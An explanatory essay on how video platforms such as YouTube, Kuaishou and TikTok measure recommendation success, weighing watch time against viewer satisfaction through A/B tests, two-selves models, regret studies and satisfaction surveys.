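A live test corrects many of these errors, but it runs for a limited time. YouTube later reported that watch time had risen after it stopped recommending tabloid-style videos. According to Goodrow's chapter, however, watch time was down by half a percent after three weeks and took about three months to recover and begin to grow. A team that applied the usual rule to a two-week test would have cancelled a change that was good for viewers and eventually increased watch time.

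People who quit can distort the result as well. For example, 100 viewers might watch a total of 4,000 minutes a day, an average of 40 each. If a change drives away five light viewers who watch 10 minutes each, total viewing falls by about 1%, but the average among the remaining 95 rises to 41.6 minutes, an apparent gain of 4%. Analysts can avoid this by counting everyone who started the test, including those who left, but that doesn't include people who gave up on the site before the test began.

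An average gain can also hide differences between groups of users. LinkedIn's new ranker raised time spent by 2.1% overall. The gain was 2.38% among daily visitors and 0.82% among people who visited about once a month, and the test found no significant change among new members. Heavy users supply most of the minutes and most of the training data, so a team can reach its target mainly by serving them.

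Some changes also appear to work only by chance. YouTube has hundreds of experiments running at any time, according to Beaupré. If a company tested 1,000 changes that had no effect, about 25 would still show a significant gain at the 5% level. Repeating the tests would show that most of these gains were false, but a team that has already announced a success has little reason to ask for a repeat.

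### The launch decision

In the September 2026 interview, Beaupré said that YouTube would not have shipped a redesign of its desktop homepage if it had reduced viewership. The redesign, about two years earlier, had made the thumbnails larger and left room for fewer of them. Some creators suspected that it had reduced viewing of long videos. Beaupré said it had increased it, but gave no figures.

Under that condition, a change meant to help viewers can launch only if it doesn't reduce watch time. *Learning to Alleviate Familiarity Bias in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes one that YouTube launched, which corrected the ranker's tendency to overrate familiar creators and topics. It moved watch time towards videos that were new to the viewer, while the total stayed level or rose slightly. An equally welcome change that led people to stop watching half an hour earlier, and to be glad they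 did, would have failed the test that Beaupré described.

Goodrow writes that YouTube sometimes accepted a loss of watch time for viewers' benefit, as it did with the tabloid videos. But once the billion-hour goal was in place, staff who proposed a change that would reduce watch time had to estimate how much it would slow progress and persuade their colleagues to accept the delay.

*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents at YouTube that have begun to do some of this work, taking changes from idea to live test. One agent runs every five minutes to propose changes, often about ten lines of code, and score them on stored data. Another runs once a day to choose which candidates to test live and which tests to stop. Both use a shared journal of past results, so the first agent can avoid ideas that scored well on stored data but then failed with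 viewers. YouTube has launched several of the changes.

The agents can also redefine a good recommendation. In one example, an agent searches the logs and finds that videos people share have higher watch time, which becomes the basis for a new reward. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model can do well on a badly defined reward and leave viewers less satisfied, so the final decision depends on the live measures. They don't name those measures, which they call business metrics in one place and long-term satisfaction in another. The agents have no salaries or reputations to protect, but they still depend on whatever the company can measure within days or weeks.

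### Did MTRec make viewers more satisfied?

The difficulty of moving beyond watch time is clearest in research that tries to do so. *MTRec* (2025), by researchers from three universities and Huawei, starts from the observation that people click on things they end up disliking. It aims to infer their "mental reward", the satisfaction they privately feel after each action, without asking them.

The method is inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches for the behaviour that earns the most of it. The inverse version starts with behaviour, assumes that people are already earning as much reward as they can, and works out what the reward must be. In simplified form:

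satisfaction with this video = total value of watching it − discount × value of what comes next

An action's total value includes the value the viewer can expect afterwards, and the model assigns higher values to actions that people take more reliably. If watching has a total value of 5, what comes next is worth 4 and the discount is 0.9, the estimated satisfaction is 5 − 0.9 × 4 = 1.4. *MTRec* estimates a range of values instead of a single one because the same video can please someone one day and not another. The recommender then learns both to predict clicks and to favour high estimated satisfaction.

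The researchers tested the method for seven days on a short-video platform with tens of millions of daily users. Average viewing time was about 7% higher than with the existing model, and they concluded that the quality of the recommendations had improved.

The effect in the *MTRec* test is large. *UniFormer* (2026) reports that a new ranking model raised watch time on Kuaishou's two apps by 0.7% and 1.1% in a seven-day test, and even those gains are well above what the company's engineers have called typical. Much of the difference may be explained by the existing model in the *MTRec* test, which had learned only whether people clicked, so any signal that reflected what they did afterwards might have increased viewing. A model trained directly on watch time would have been harder to beat, but the live test didn't include one.

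The result is good evidence that the new model made people watch more that week. It can't show that they were more satisfied, because viewing would also have risen if the model had become better at finding videos that are hard to stop watching. The method can't separate the two cases either, because its central assumption is that people always act to maximise their satisfaction. Under that assumption, someone who keeps swiping out of habit must be enjoying it. This is revealed preference again, applied to a sequence of choices instead of one click.

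Two indirect checks provide little evidence that the satisfaction estimates are accurate. In data on Amazon book reviews, estimated satisfaction fell over a person's first ten steps, which the researchers attribute to people getting tired. But each step was a review, and people may write reviews weeks apart. The model also estimated low satisfaction for many actions that people had taken. The researchers treat this as a sign that behaviour and preference differ, but inaccurate estimates would produce the same result.

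They admit that they have no thorough way to evaluate the satisfaction model, and they plan large studies with people. A smaller study could have settled the main question. By the rule of thumb above, detecting a difference of a tenth of a star takes about 1,600 ratings per group, which requires 800,000 viewers per group if one in 500 responds. A platform of that size could have collected these ratings during the same week.

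### Do shared metrics protect viewers?

Engineers can reasonably reply that without a shared metric, whoever had the most seniority or the strongest opinions would decide what everyone sees, and that designers' hunches about viewers are often wrong. YouTube used to assume that showing more thumbnails on a screen would make people more likely to find something they liked. Beaupré said that testing suggested the opposite, and that people with too many choices sometimes choose nothing.

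Designers who rely on intuition can misjudge why people do or don't use even a simple button. When YouTube asked heavy viewers of certain channels why they hadn't subscribed, some said they couldn't afford to, though subscribing is free. Other users subscribed to channels they never watched, to show support for the creator.

A shared metric also makes it harder for a team to claim success based on whichever number happened to go up. That protects viewers from changes that don't work and the company from paying for them. Before Goodrow and his colleagues narrowed YouTube's objectives, the company had hundreds of competing objectives every quarter, and it would have been hard to hold anyone accountable for viewers' satisfaction or anything else.

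But the discipline applies to the changes a team tests against the metric, and someone has to choose the metric first. Goodrow's belief that a viewer is happier with part of a long video than with all of a short one was a designer's hunch, and YouTube used it for years to judge every other idea. The decision on tabloid videos did help viewers, and it went ahead because staff trusted their own judgement over the metric until the numbers recovered.

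## Does more watching mean that viewers are better off?

More watching would mean that viewers are better off if people always chose what was best for them. Someone who watched for another hour could have gone to bed or called a friend, so the extra hour would be worth more to them than either. Platforms rely on this assumption, known as revealed preference, whenever they treat a rise in watch time as good for viewers.

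Several arguments support the assumption. Viewers know their own moods, tastes and alternatives far better than an engineer does. Choosing to watch also means giving up a little time, while praising a documentary in a survey requires no sacrifice. And anyone who rejects the evidence of people's choices has to rely on the judgement of someone else, who may not share their tastes.

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) accept that it is reasonable to assume more watching means a viewer is better off, if that viewer has no inner conflict. Such a person leaves as soon as they would rather do something else, so if the videos are equally good, a longer session means a happier viewer. But people also do things they would rather not do. For example, a party guest who has just emptied a bowl of potato chips may hope the host won't refill it.

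### Two selves and a well-meaning platform

Kleinberg and colleagues model the viewer as two selves who share control. The impulsive self reacts to the current video, while the reflective self thinks ahead. The platform in the model wants only to make viewers happy, so greed for advertising can't explain anything that goes wrong. However, it can observe only what people do. (The researchers thank Cristos Goodrow, who persuaded YouTube to adopt watch time, for his feedback.)

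Four quantities determine what happens in a session:

- *v* is the average value of a video to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of spending the same time elsewhere.
- *q* is the chance, after each video, that the reflective self still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that a video makes the impulsive self carry on to the next one before the reflective self can decide.

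At first, the viewer gains v − W from each video, and this lasts for 1/(1 − q) videos on average. Then the reflective self has had enough. Further videos are worth nothing to it and still cost W each, but the impulsive self carries on for another p/(1 − p) videos on average. Adding the two phases gives:

expected utility = the larger of 0 and (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

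Utility here means the viewer's net gain, as the reflective self judges it. It can't fall below zero because the reflective self decides whether to open the app. If that self expects a net loss, the viewer doesn't open the app and the session length is zero.

The table shows five invented feeds, with W set at 1.

| Feed | v | q | p | Videos per session | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 5.25 | 2.25 |
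| Harder to stop | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 7.33 | 0.17 |
| Harder still to stop | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 1.5 | 0.859 | 0.2 | 7.33 | 3.29 |
| Interesting for longer, but each video is worth less | 1.3 | 0.859 | 0.2 | 7.33 | 1.88 |

At the starting point, the viewer wants five videos and gains 0.5 from each, for a total of 2.5. They then watch an average of 0.25 videos too many, which reduces that gain by 0.25. When p rises to 0.7, they still want five videos but watch an average of 2.33 too many, which removes almost all of the gain. At 0.75, they would expect to watch three too many and lose more than they gained, so they quit.

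If a platform raised p gradually, this viewer's sessions would lengthen to 7.5 videos, at a p of about 0.714, and then the viewer would quit the platform altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey". They prove that if the platform can change only p, the feed with the longest sessions has a value of exactly zero to the viewer.

### The same result from three different feeds

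Suppose a team runs an A/B test of the starting feed against one of the others and finds that sessions grow from 5.25 videos to 7.33, a rise of 40%. Three feeds in the table would produce that result. One raises the viewer's utility by nearly half, one lowers it by about a sixth, and one lowers it by more than 90%. With more people in the test, the team could measure session length more precisely, but that wouldn't help it tell these feeds apart.

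The last feed in the table harms the viewer without strengthening the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough, like the 11-minute repair of a dripping tap. They prove that if the feed with the longest sessions isn't the best for the viewer, it must either be harder to stop watching or hold the viewer's interest for longer with less valuable videos.

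In the model, reducing watching doesn't always help viewers, because videos that are hard to stop may also be more enjoyable. Suppose that p and v rise together from p = 0 and v = 1.5, so that every 0.1 added to p also adds 0.1 to v. With q still at 0.8, utility rises from 2.5 to a peak of about 4.0, where p is 0.55 and sessions average 6.2 videos. After that, sessions keep growing, to 11.9 videos, while utility falls to zero. A team that increased watching would make viewers better off until the peak and worse off after it, but the viewing data would look like steady progress throughout.

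Maximising engagement comes close to maximising utility when no video is very hard to stop watching and all videos have roughly equal value. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest evidence that would help to show whether a real platform meets those conditions. If sessions get longer while fewer people visit, the feed has probably become harder to stop watching. If autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, gossip is probably harder to stop watching. Platforms can also compare survey answers with session lengths.

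The number of suggestions on the screen matters too. If each thumbnail has a 10% chance of tempting the impulsive self, the chance that at least one does is 34% with four thumbnails (1 − 0.9⁴) and 65% with ten. More suggestions help the reflective self find something better, but also make it less likely that the reflective self gets to choose. In the model, the number that maximises watching is usually higher than the number that is best for the viewer, though not always, because some viewers become pickier when they have more options and end up watching less and enjoying it more.

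There is also reason to expect real recommenders to drift towards feeds that are hard to stop watching. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that quick, emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered judgements because they are more frequent and more alike from person to person. A model rewarded for accurate predictions will therefore learn more about viewers' impulses than about their considered judgements. The argument is theoretical, and Lerman presents no new measurements to support it.

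### Lasting value and momentary pull

In Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, the conflict concerns which video people pick rather than when they stop. Each video has some lasting value for a viewer, which the researchers call enrichment, and some momentary pull, which they call temptation. People weigh up both when they choose and when they rate:

choice score = c × lasting value + (1 − c) × momentary pull

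rating score = r × lasting value + (1 − r) × momentary pull

The method assumes that r is larger than c, because people reflect more when they rate a video than when they choose one. If c = 0.25 and r = 0.75, a documentary with a lasting value of 8 and a pull of 2 gets a choice score of 3.5 and a rating score of 6.5. A prank video with a lasting value of 3 and a pull of 9 scores 7.5 for choice and 4.5 for rating. The viewer picks the prank video but would give the documentary a higher rating, and this difference lets software estimate the two qualities separately.

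Recommending the videos with the most lasting value often fails because people don't watch them. Anwar and colleagues report that one of them once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which runs for nearly four hours, from Netflix's DVD service and returned it unwatched four months later. They also cite a study of the DVD rental service Quickflix that found customers watched films in a different order from the one in which they had queued them.

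Their recommender therefore considers what the viewer will do if they turn the suggestion down:

expected value = chance of being chosen × lasting value + (1 − chance of being chosen) × lasting value of the alternative

The best suggestion depends on what the viewer would otherwise be doing. In an invented example, scrolling aimlessly has a lasting value of 1, while studying for an exam has a lasting value of 8.

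| Suggestion | Lasting value | Chance of being chosen | Expected value if the alternative is scrolling | Expected value if the alternative is studying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture | 9 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 8.1 |
| Popular science | 6 | 0.6 | 4.0 | 6.8 |
| Cat videos | 2 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.6 |

The popular science video is best for the person who would otherwise scroll, because it is attractive enough to draw them away from scrolling. The lecture is best for the student, mainly because nine times out of ten the student will ignore it and go back to work. If the platform had nothing better than studying to offer, it should suggest nothing, or only something easy to resist. An extra suggestion is harmless in an ordinary recommender, but here it can leave the viewer worse off. A business that earns money from viewing has little reason to follow this rule.

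The method needs more information than most platforms collect: a record of what each viewer could have chosen, ratings that reflect lasting value more closely than choices do, and an estimate of how worthwhile the viewer's time off the platform is. The researchers suggest using short surveys for the last of these. They also assume that the appeal of people's other options follows a bell curve and is unrelated to how worthwhile those options are, although studying, for example, tends to be less tempting and more worthwhile than scrolling.

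Anwar and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 simulated viewers, then on film ratings from the website MovieLens. It beat recommenders based on clicks or ratings in both tests. But the MovieLens data don't record which films people turned down, so the researchers reconstructed those choices from the times of the ratings. They also assumed that the ratings were free of temptation, and used the resulting estimates as the true tastes of the simulated viewers. The results show that the method works if its assumptions about viewers are right, but no real viewer has received its recommendations.

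They expect the method to suit YouTube and Netflix better than social networks, where people take in each post almost as soon as it appears. By the same reasoning, it may suit a short-video feed less well than a page of thumbnails, because each clip starts before the viewer has chosen it.

### How far ahead a viewer has to think

Viewers can also try to train a recommender by refusing videos they don't want. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) works out how much foresight this takes when the recommender is designed to maximize watch time. In the model, a viewer's reflective self decides whether to start a video, and their impulsive self decides how long to keep watching.

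Suppose a tempting video holds a viewer for 20 minutes on average and a more rewarding one for 5. If the viewer accepts both whenever they appear, the recommender gets more watch time by offering the tempting one. To reverse this, the viewer has to accept the tempting video less than 25% of the time (5/20). Each time the viewer refuses it, they give up some enjoyment now for a better feed later.

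One person's refusals may have little immediate effect if many similar-looking viewers really do prefer the tempting video. In that case, refusing is worthwhile only for someone who looks far enough ahead:

minimum horizon = R / (R − T)

R is the viewer's reward from the rewarding video and T is their reward from the tempting one. The horizon is roughly how many recommendations ahead the viewer considers. If R is 10 and T is 5, a viewer has to look two recommendations ahead for the tempting video to be worth rejecting. If T is 8 they have to look five ahead, and if T is 9, ten. It is therefore hardest to get the feed to stop recommending videos that are nearly as good as what the viewer wanted. A viewer who doesn't look far enough ahead will accept everything, and the feed won't change.

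A button that takes a little effort to press can make this easier, because viewers can show what they want without refusing every tempting video. The horizon becomes:

minimum horizon with a button = (R − mT + cost of pressing) / (R − T)

Here m is the time the viewer spends on the rewarding video divided by the time they spend on the tempting one. With R = 10, T = 8 and a cost of 0.5, the button reduces the horizon from 5 to 4.25 if the tempting video lasts four times as long, and to about 2 if it lasts only 25% longer. Shirali concludes that even a small costly signal can significantly reduce the burden, but by this formula the signal helps least with the videos that hold people longest.

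Real viewers probably face a harder task than the viewers in Shirali's model. Shirali assumes that viewers know how rewarding each video will be and that the recommender has accurate information about their strategy. Simulated viewers on YouTube Shorts shifted their recommendations with less than a minute of extra watching, so a distracted person could undo their efforts to train the recommender without noticing.

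### What people regret

Regret is a way to check whether people watch longer than they wanted to. In *Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026), 21 people aged 18 to 33, mostly undergraduates, answered questions after 1,445 social media sessions over a week. The gap between how long they had meant to stay and how long they thought they had stayed predicted regret about twice as strongly as session length did (coefficients of 0.76 and 0.36). When the researchers analyzed both together, the coefficient for length fell to 0.18.

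This fits the two-selves model well. The first term in the formula for session length, 1/(1 − q), is the number of videos the viewer wanted, and the second, p/(1 − p), is the overrun. A long planned session should cause little regret, and a short unplanned one may cause a lot. However, people reported both the gap and the regret after the session, so a bad mood could have inflated both.

Participants also regretted sessions more at night and after using apps for work or study, when they had something more valuable to do (a high W in the model). Ahmed and colleagues cite an earlier study of 86,402 sessions of app use, in which a session's length did not predict how meaningful or problematic people found it. Whether they had opened the app out of habit or for a purpose predicted this better.

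*What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024) used a language model to analyse 34,000 screenshots from people's phones and reached similar conclusions. Participants felt most regret when they had no specific goal. They regretted algorithmically recommended content more than messaging or searching for information. In over 60% of cases, people who had meant to communicate with someone drifted into browsing, which increased their regret slightly. But people may turn to recommended content when they are already bored or putting something off, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the regret the recommendations caused.

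Both studies cover social media in general, and a feed of friends' posts may affect people differently from a feed of videos. *SwitchTube* (Lukoff and colleagues, 2023) is about YouTube specifically. In its field experiment, 46 people answered separate questions about short-term pleasure and about whether their viewing fitted their long-term goals. A single star rating would not distinguish between the two. The participants spent a median of 87 minutes a day in YouTube's mobile app, compared with 34 minutes among everyone who answered the initial survey, so they aren't representative of ordinary viewers.

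### When people gain or lose access

Experiments and before-and-after comparisons avoid some of the problems with asking people how they feel about a session. In Agarwal and Ananthakrishnan's *Impact of Short-Form Videos on Screentime and Sleep*, heavy TikTok users spent an average of 221 more minutes a week (about half an hour a day) on their phones after adopting the app. They used other social media and games less, but not by enough to offset the new viewing. The increase was largest late at night, and heavy users went to bed later and slept moderately less. Light users showed no change.

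The data came from people who had agreed to share their phone activity, according to the UW Foster School of Business, so the results don't depend on anyone's memory. But people chose when to install TikTok, and some may have installed it when they had more free time. Heavy users are also defined by how much they watched after installing it. The study measured time and sleep, and someone who lost 20 minutes of sleep might still think the videos were worth it.

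In the largest experiments on giving up an app, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 US election (*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, 2025). People who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than those who left for one week. The gain for Instagram was 0.041 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the Facebook gain would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

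Reason (2025) reports samples of 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, notes that eight of the researchers worked for Meta, and concludes that the study found little evidence of harm. The effect is small on average, but the average could hide larger gains for some people and losses for others. The weeks before an election may also have been an unusually unpleasant time to be on Facebook.

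Even a small gain is hard to reconcile with the two-selves model, though. In the model, the reflective self opens the app only if it expects to benefit, so taking the app away should never leave people better off. If emotional state is a fair measure of welfare, either people overestimate how much they will benefit from a visit or the impulsive self often opens the app too.

*Effect of impact mechanism and intervention measures on sleep quality* reports an experiment closer to video viewing, an eight-week trial with students at one Chinese university who were addicted to short videos.

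The students improved over the eight weeks, but the researchers didn't follow them afterwards, so the changes may have faded. The students also had an addiction, so we can't infer from their results what less viewing would do for everyone else.

### When people watch because others do

A person can have perfect self-control and still be worse off because an app exists. If all your friends are on TikTok, leaving means missing what they talk about, so you may stay even though you would prefer that nobody used it. An early brief on *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* reported that users wanted to be paid $59 to deactivate TikTok if others stayed, but would pay $28 to have everyone leave, including themselves.

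The published version of *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with college students in which real money was at stake. By the standard measure, which takes other people's use as given, TikTok and Instagram made students better off. The result turned negative when the researchers included the harm to people who don't use the apps. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, students without a TikTok account would pay $67 to have others deactivate theirs.

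This is a separate objection to revealed preference, because each student's choice to stay is sensible given what everyone else is doing. The experiment measured the value of the whole TikTok app, so it can't show whether a different ranking of the same videos would leave students better off.

### Evidence that personalisation helps

Other evidence suggests that good recommendations benefit people. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, used the viewing records of two million Netflix subscribers in the US to estimate how much viewing would fall if the company replaced its recommender. The estimated fall was 4% with the kind of system Netflix used a decade earlier, 12% if everyone were recommended the most popular titles and 16% with random suggestions. The first two replacements would also reduce the variety of what people watched.

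Zielnicki and colleagues also asked why people who are recommended a title on Netflix are so much more likely to watch it than an average subscriber who hasn't seen the recommendation. They attribute 51.3% of the difference to existing taste and 41.9% to targeting, meaning that Netflix picks people on whom a recommendation has an unusually large effect. They attribute the remaining 6.8% to the effect that a recommendation would have on anyone. As a check, they compared their model's predictions of how viewers switch between titles with the results of a randomised experiment, and found a correlation of 0.86.

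These figures make it hard to argue that Netflix's recommender works mainly by putting titles in front of people. But good targeting could also serve the tastes people have when they act on impulse. The researchers argue that viewing and variety are associated with long-term satisfaction and staying subscribed, but they decline to make precise claims about the value to viewers. Five of the six researchers were Netflix employees with a financial stake in the company, and the sixth had been a paid contractor.

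Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, describe a large field experiment in online shopping by Donnelly and colleagues. It found that personalised rankings gave shoppers substantially more value than a list of bestsellers, though some gained much more than others. Zielnicki and colleagues identify the site as the furniture retailer Wayfair. Someone who spends $800 on a sofa shows that they value it at $800 or more, at least at the time. Watching a free video takes only a few minutes, which are much easier to give away without thinking.

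Uğurel and Yabe propose that a recommender for outings should suggest one only if it is likely enough to be worth the trip. They tested the idea on simulated travellers. A video platform following this rule would have to estimate W, the value of what the viewer would otherwise be doing, and show nothing when its videos were worth less than W.

### Which self is right?

Kleinberg and colleagues state that they treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones. This choice has a large effect on the results, although the viewing records would be the same without it. In the table, the feed with p = 0.7 has a utility of only 0.17 because the viewer's enjoyment of the 2.33 extra videos counts for nothing. If it counted as 0.6 per video, the utility would be 2.5 − 2.33 × (1 − 0.6), or about 1.57. If it counted as more than 1 per video, the extra watching would be a benefit.

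People can also be wrong about what they think, on reflection, they should watch. Someone may queue up a serious film because they want to be a person who watches serious films, and then have a better evening watching a comedy. If they regret it the next morning, that is only one judgement, made when they have to get up and no longer feel the enjoyment.

Some psychologists doubt that people have two selves. Ahmed and colleagues favour the view that people make a single calculation at each moment, weighing the expected reward against the effort and whatever they would have to give up. Social media scores well because it offers quick rewards for almost no effort. If this is right, a platform could help by making the alternatives more noticeable, without having to decide which self to serve.

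The models simplify in other ways. Kleinberg and colleagues treat each video as a random draw from the same mix and assume that viewers can accurately predict a visit's value. They leave out habits that build up over months, which they say may play a major role in overconsumption. Shirali lets the same person want different things in different sessions, such as calm music while working and a favourite singer in the evening, but assumes that their aim stays fixed during each session. Under that assumption, a viewer who opens YouTube to learn how to fix a tap and discovers a love of woodworking would count as having strayed from their aim.

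Anwar and colleagues suggest asking viewers at the start whether they want recommendations based on lasting value or on engagement. They expect that people would always choose lasting value, because people answer such a question reflectively. For the same reason, the answer would be weak evidence that their reflective preferences should take priority. Viewers asked again halfway through an enjoyable evening might answer differently, and the platform would still have to choose between the two answers.

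## Why is viewer welfare hard to specify as an objective?

To serve its viewers' welfare, a platform would have to turn that aim into a number for every video it might recommend. YouTube has explained how it tries to do this more fully than most companies have. It surveys a sample of viewers, who rate a video they watched from one to five stars. It asks those who give one or two stars what was wrong, and those who give four or five what was good, for example whether the video was inspirational or meaningful. YouTube counts only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime".

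A model then predicts everyone else's ratings, and YouTube checks its predictions against answers it held back from the training.

Suppose a viewer watches a 20-minute video they would give five stars, a 30-minute one they would give three, and a 10-minute one they would give one. Their watch time is 60 minutes, but their valued watchtime is 20, because only videos rated four or five stars count. Improving the three-star video enough to earn four stars would add 30 minutes of valued watchtime, while making it bad enough to earn one star would leave the total unchanged.

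Todd Beaupré described the purpose of such measures in an interview reported in Search Engine Journal's *How YouTube's Recommendation System Works In 2025*. He said YouTube wants to know what viewers do, but also "how do they feel about the time they're spending". Valued watchtime reflects those feelings better than minutes watched, although it still favours long videos. Better statistics can reduce the remaining problems with the survey, but more data won't settle what the survey should measure.

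### Few viewers answer, and satisfied viewers answer more

Kuaishou asks viewers whether they are satisfied on about 0.5% of video views, and fewer than 2% of those questions get a click, as Li, He and colleagues report in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026). That is less than one answer for every 10,000 views. Asking more often would interrupt more viewers.

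The people who answer also differ from those who don't. On a large platform that Google researchers studied in 2020, about 2% of surveys got a response, and response rates were higher where ratings were higher. Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, correct for this by giving more weight to answers from people who seldom respond:

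weight of an answer = 1 / predicted chance of getting an answer

Suppose that 1,000 frequent viewers and 1,000 occasional viewers see a survey. The frequent viewers are all satisfied and 3% of them answer, while the occasional viewers are all dissatisfied and 1% answer. The platform gets 30 satisfied answers and 10 dissatisfied ones, so 75% of its respondents are satisfied. Weighting each answer by the inverse of its group's response rate, 1/0.03 for frequent viewers and 1/0.01 for occasional viewers, restores the true figure of 50%.

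The correction works here because the platform can tell frequent viewers from occasional ones. If two people look identical in the data and only the satisfied one answers, no weighting can recover the other's opinion. Christakopoulou and colleagues also capped the weights so that a few answers from people who rarely respond could not dominate the model. The cap leaves some of the bias in place. In a live test, the corrected model still reduced unsatisfying viewing overall, with the largest reduction among people who rarely respond.

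TikTok uses the same kind of weighting, according to *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024). The weighting helped the company's model distinguish "I don't like it" from other survey answers. Given one of each, the model ranked them correctly 76.6% of the time, up from 74.2%. But TikTok rarely gets several answers from the same person, so it can't use surveys to check whether the model puts one viewer's videos in the right order. It uses likes, shares, dislikes and reports instead. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that some people may answer at random.

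The timing of a survey matters too. Kuaishou's question appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so people who swipe away immediately never get to say why.

### The wording changes what a high rating means

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a day-long workshop with 18 participants from seven large platforms, three universities and an institute. Participants found it hard to get survey answers other than four or five on a five-point scale. If nearly every video gets a four or five, a measure that counts those answers will be nearly the same as total watch time. YouTube once addressed this by offering mostly positive options, from "not good" through "very good" to "absolutely outstanding".

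People can also become more satisfied when their recommendations haven't changed. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* cites evidence that placebo controls, which look as if they adjust the feed but don't, can have this effect. A company that maximised survey scores could therefore succeed partly by adding placebo controls.

### A prediction built from the behaviour it should correct

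Platforms turned to surveys because clicks and watch time can mislead, but the models that predict missing survey answers commonly use clicks and watch time as inputs. A viewer might watch every prank video to the end but give each one two stars if asked. If most people who finish prank videos like them, the model will predict that this viewer does too, and the recommender will keep recommending prank videos.

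One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of around 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, though it could do better in some cases. If predictions and answers both followed bell curves, a model with that correlation would put two randomly chosen videos in the right order about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Weak predictions can still be useful over billions of impressions because their errors partly average out, but they are much less useful to a viewer whose tastes are unusual for someone with their habits.

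YouTube can use the survey answers it holds back to detect such errors, at least among people who respond, but not to tell whether a four-star answer means the video did the viewer any good.

Li and colleagues tried to validate Kuaishou's survey by comparing viewers' answers with their behaviour. Viewers who said they were satisfied with a video had engaged with it more than they usually did, and dissatisfied viewers had engaged less, so people were probably not answering at random. However, if answers matched behaviour perfectly, Kuaishou would have no reason to ask. The survey is most useful where the two disagree, and an average correlation doesn't show which is right in those cases.

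The paper's main contribution is a way to keep behaviour from outweighing survey answers. A separate branch of the model learns only from surveys. Training then pushes the main ranker to place videos that viewers called satisfying above those they called dissatisfying. In a seven-day live test in two parts of the app, the measure of satisfied answers rose by 0.93% and 0.53%, and the measure of dissatisfied answers fell by 0.65% and 1.13%. These measures used viewers' actual answers, so the method did more than improve the model's own predictions. Watch time also rose by about half a percent, so Kuaishou didn't have to choose between watch time and satisfaction.

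### Good videos can add up to a bad evening

A viewer who meant to go to bed at 11 watches eight 15-minute videos between 10 and midnight and gives each of them four stars. YouTube would count all 120 minutes as valued. The viewer's complaint is about the second hour, which they can't express by answering questions about individual videos.

Platforms can ask about a longer period instead. In 2023, YouTube asked people whether that day's homepage had shown them too many clickbait videos or too few new topics. Other platforms ask about a whole session. But it is hard to tell which of several dozen recommendations caused a poor score, and any one change to the ranking usually has a small effect. Cunningham and colleagues report that such changes typically move broad measures, such as well-being, by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months.

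By a rule of thumb for A/B tests, detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations takes 16 / 0.05² = 6,400 survey answers per group, which means surveying 320,000 people per group if 2% respond. Detecting a difference of 0.01 takes 160,000 answers per group, or 8 million people surveyed. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major change to its ranking and found no difference in general well-being between people who had the change and a group that had gone without it for six months. Even with respondents split evenly between the groups, the survey could reliably have detected only differences of about 0.018 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed a smaller effect that would still matter across a billion people.

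Longer surveys are also hard to run. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building A News Recommender* (2025) describes a news service that sends its volunteers weekly questionnaires. Very few volunteers filled them in, although the researchers tried to keep them short.

The workshop participants advised aiming at something narrower than well-being, such as measurably reducing unwanted messages from strangers to teenagers. They also thought surveys about a viewing session were a useful compromise between asking people to rate a video and asking them to rate their lives. Asking whether someone stayed longer than they meant to would at least identify a viewer who planned to stop at 11 and watched for another hour.

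### Tonight's judgement and tomorrow's

People may change their minds about a video after watching it. They may enjoy a horror film but regret it when they can't sleep a few hours later, or find a language lesson tedious but be glad of it six months later when they need the language. Kuaishou deliberately asks about the immediate experience. Li and colleagues base their question on the theory of experienced utility, which holds that asking people directly how an experience feels is an effective way to learn its value.

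Some platforms ask about the last session when the next one begins. The delay gives viewers time to regret what they watched, but the survey misses anyone who didn't come back, including people annoyed enough to delete the app. A platform could instead email a random sample of viewers the next day, though fewer would answer and their memories would be less clear. It could also ask the same people both right after watching and the next day, to learn which kinds of video have the largest drop in ratings.

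From that, the platform would learn how much the two judgements differ, but it would still have to decide what to do with a video that gets five stars at night and two in the morning. The model of two selves doesn't settle that choice either.

### Viewers can be satisfied by falsehoods

YouTube gives the example of someone who is very satisfied by videos claiming that the Earth is flat. The company doesn't want to recommend such videos, however highly viewers rate them. Its surveys show that borderline videos satisfy only a very small portion of its viewers, but this doesn't solve the problem, because a personalised recommender predicts how each viewer would rate a video, and someone who believes the Earth is flat would probably give these videos five stars.

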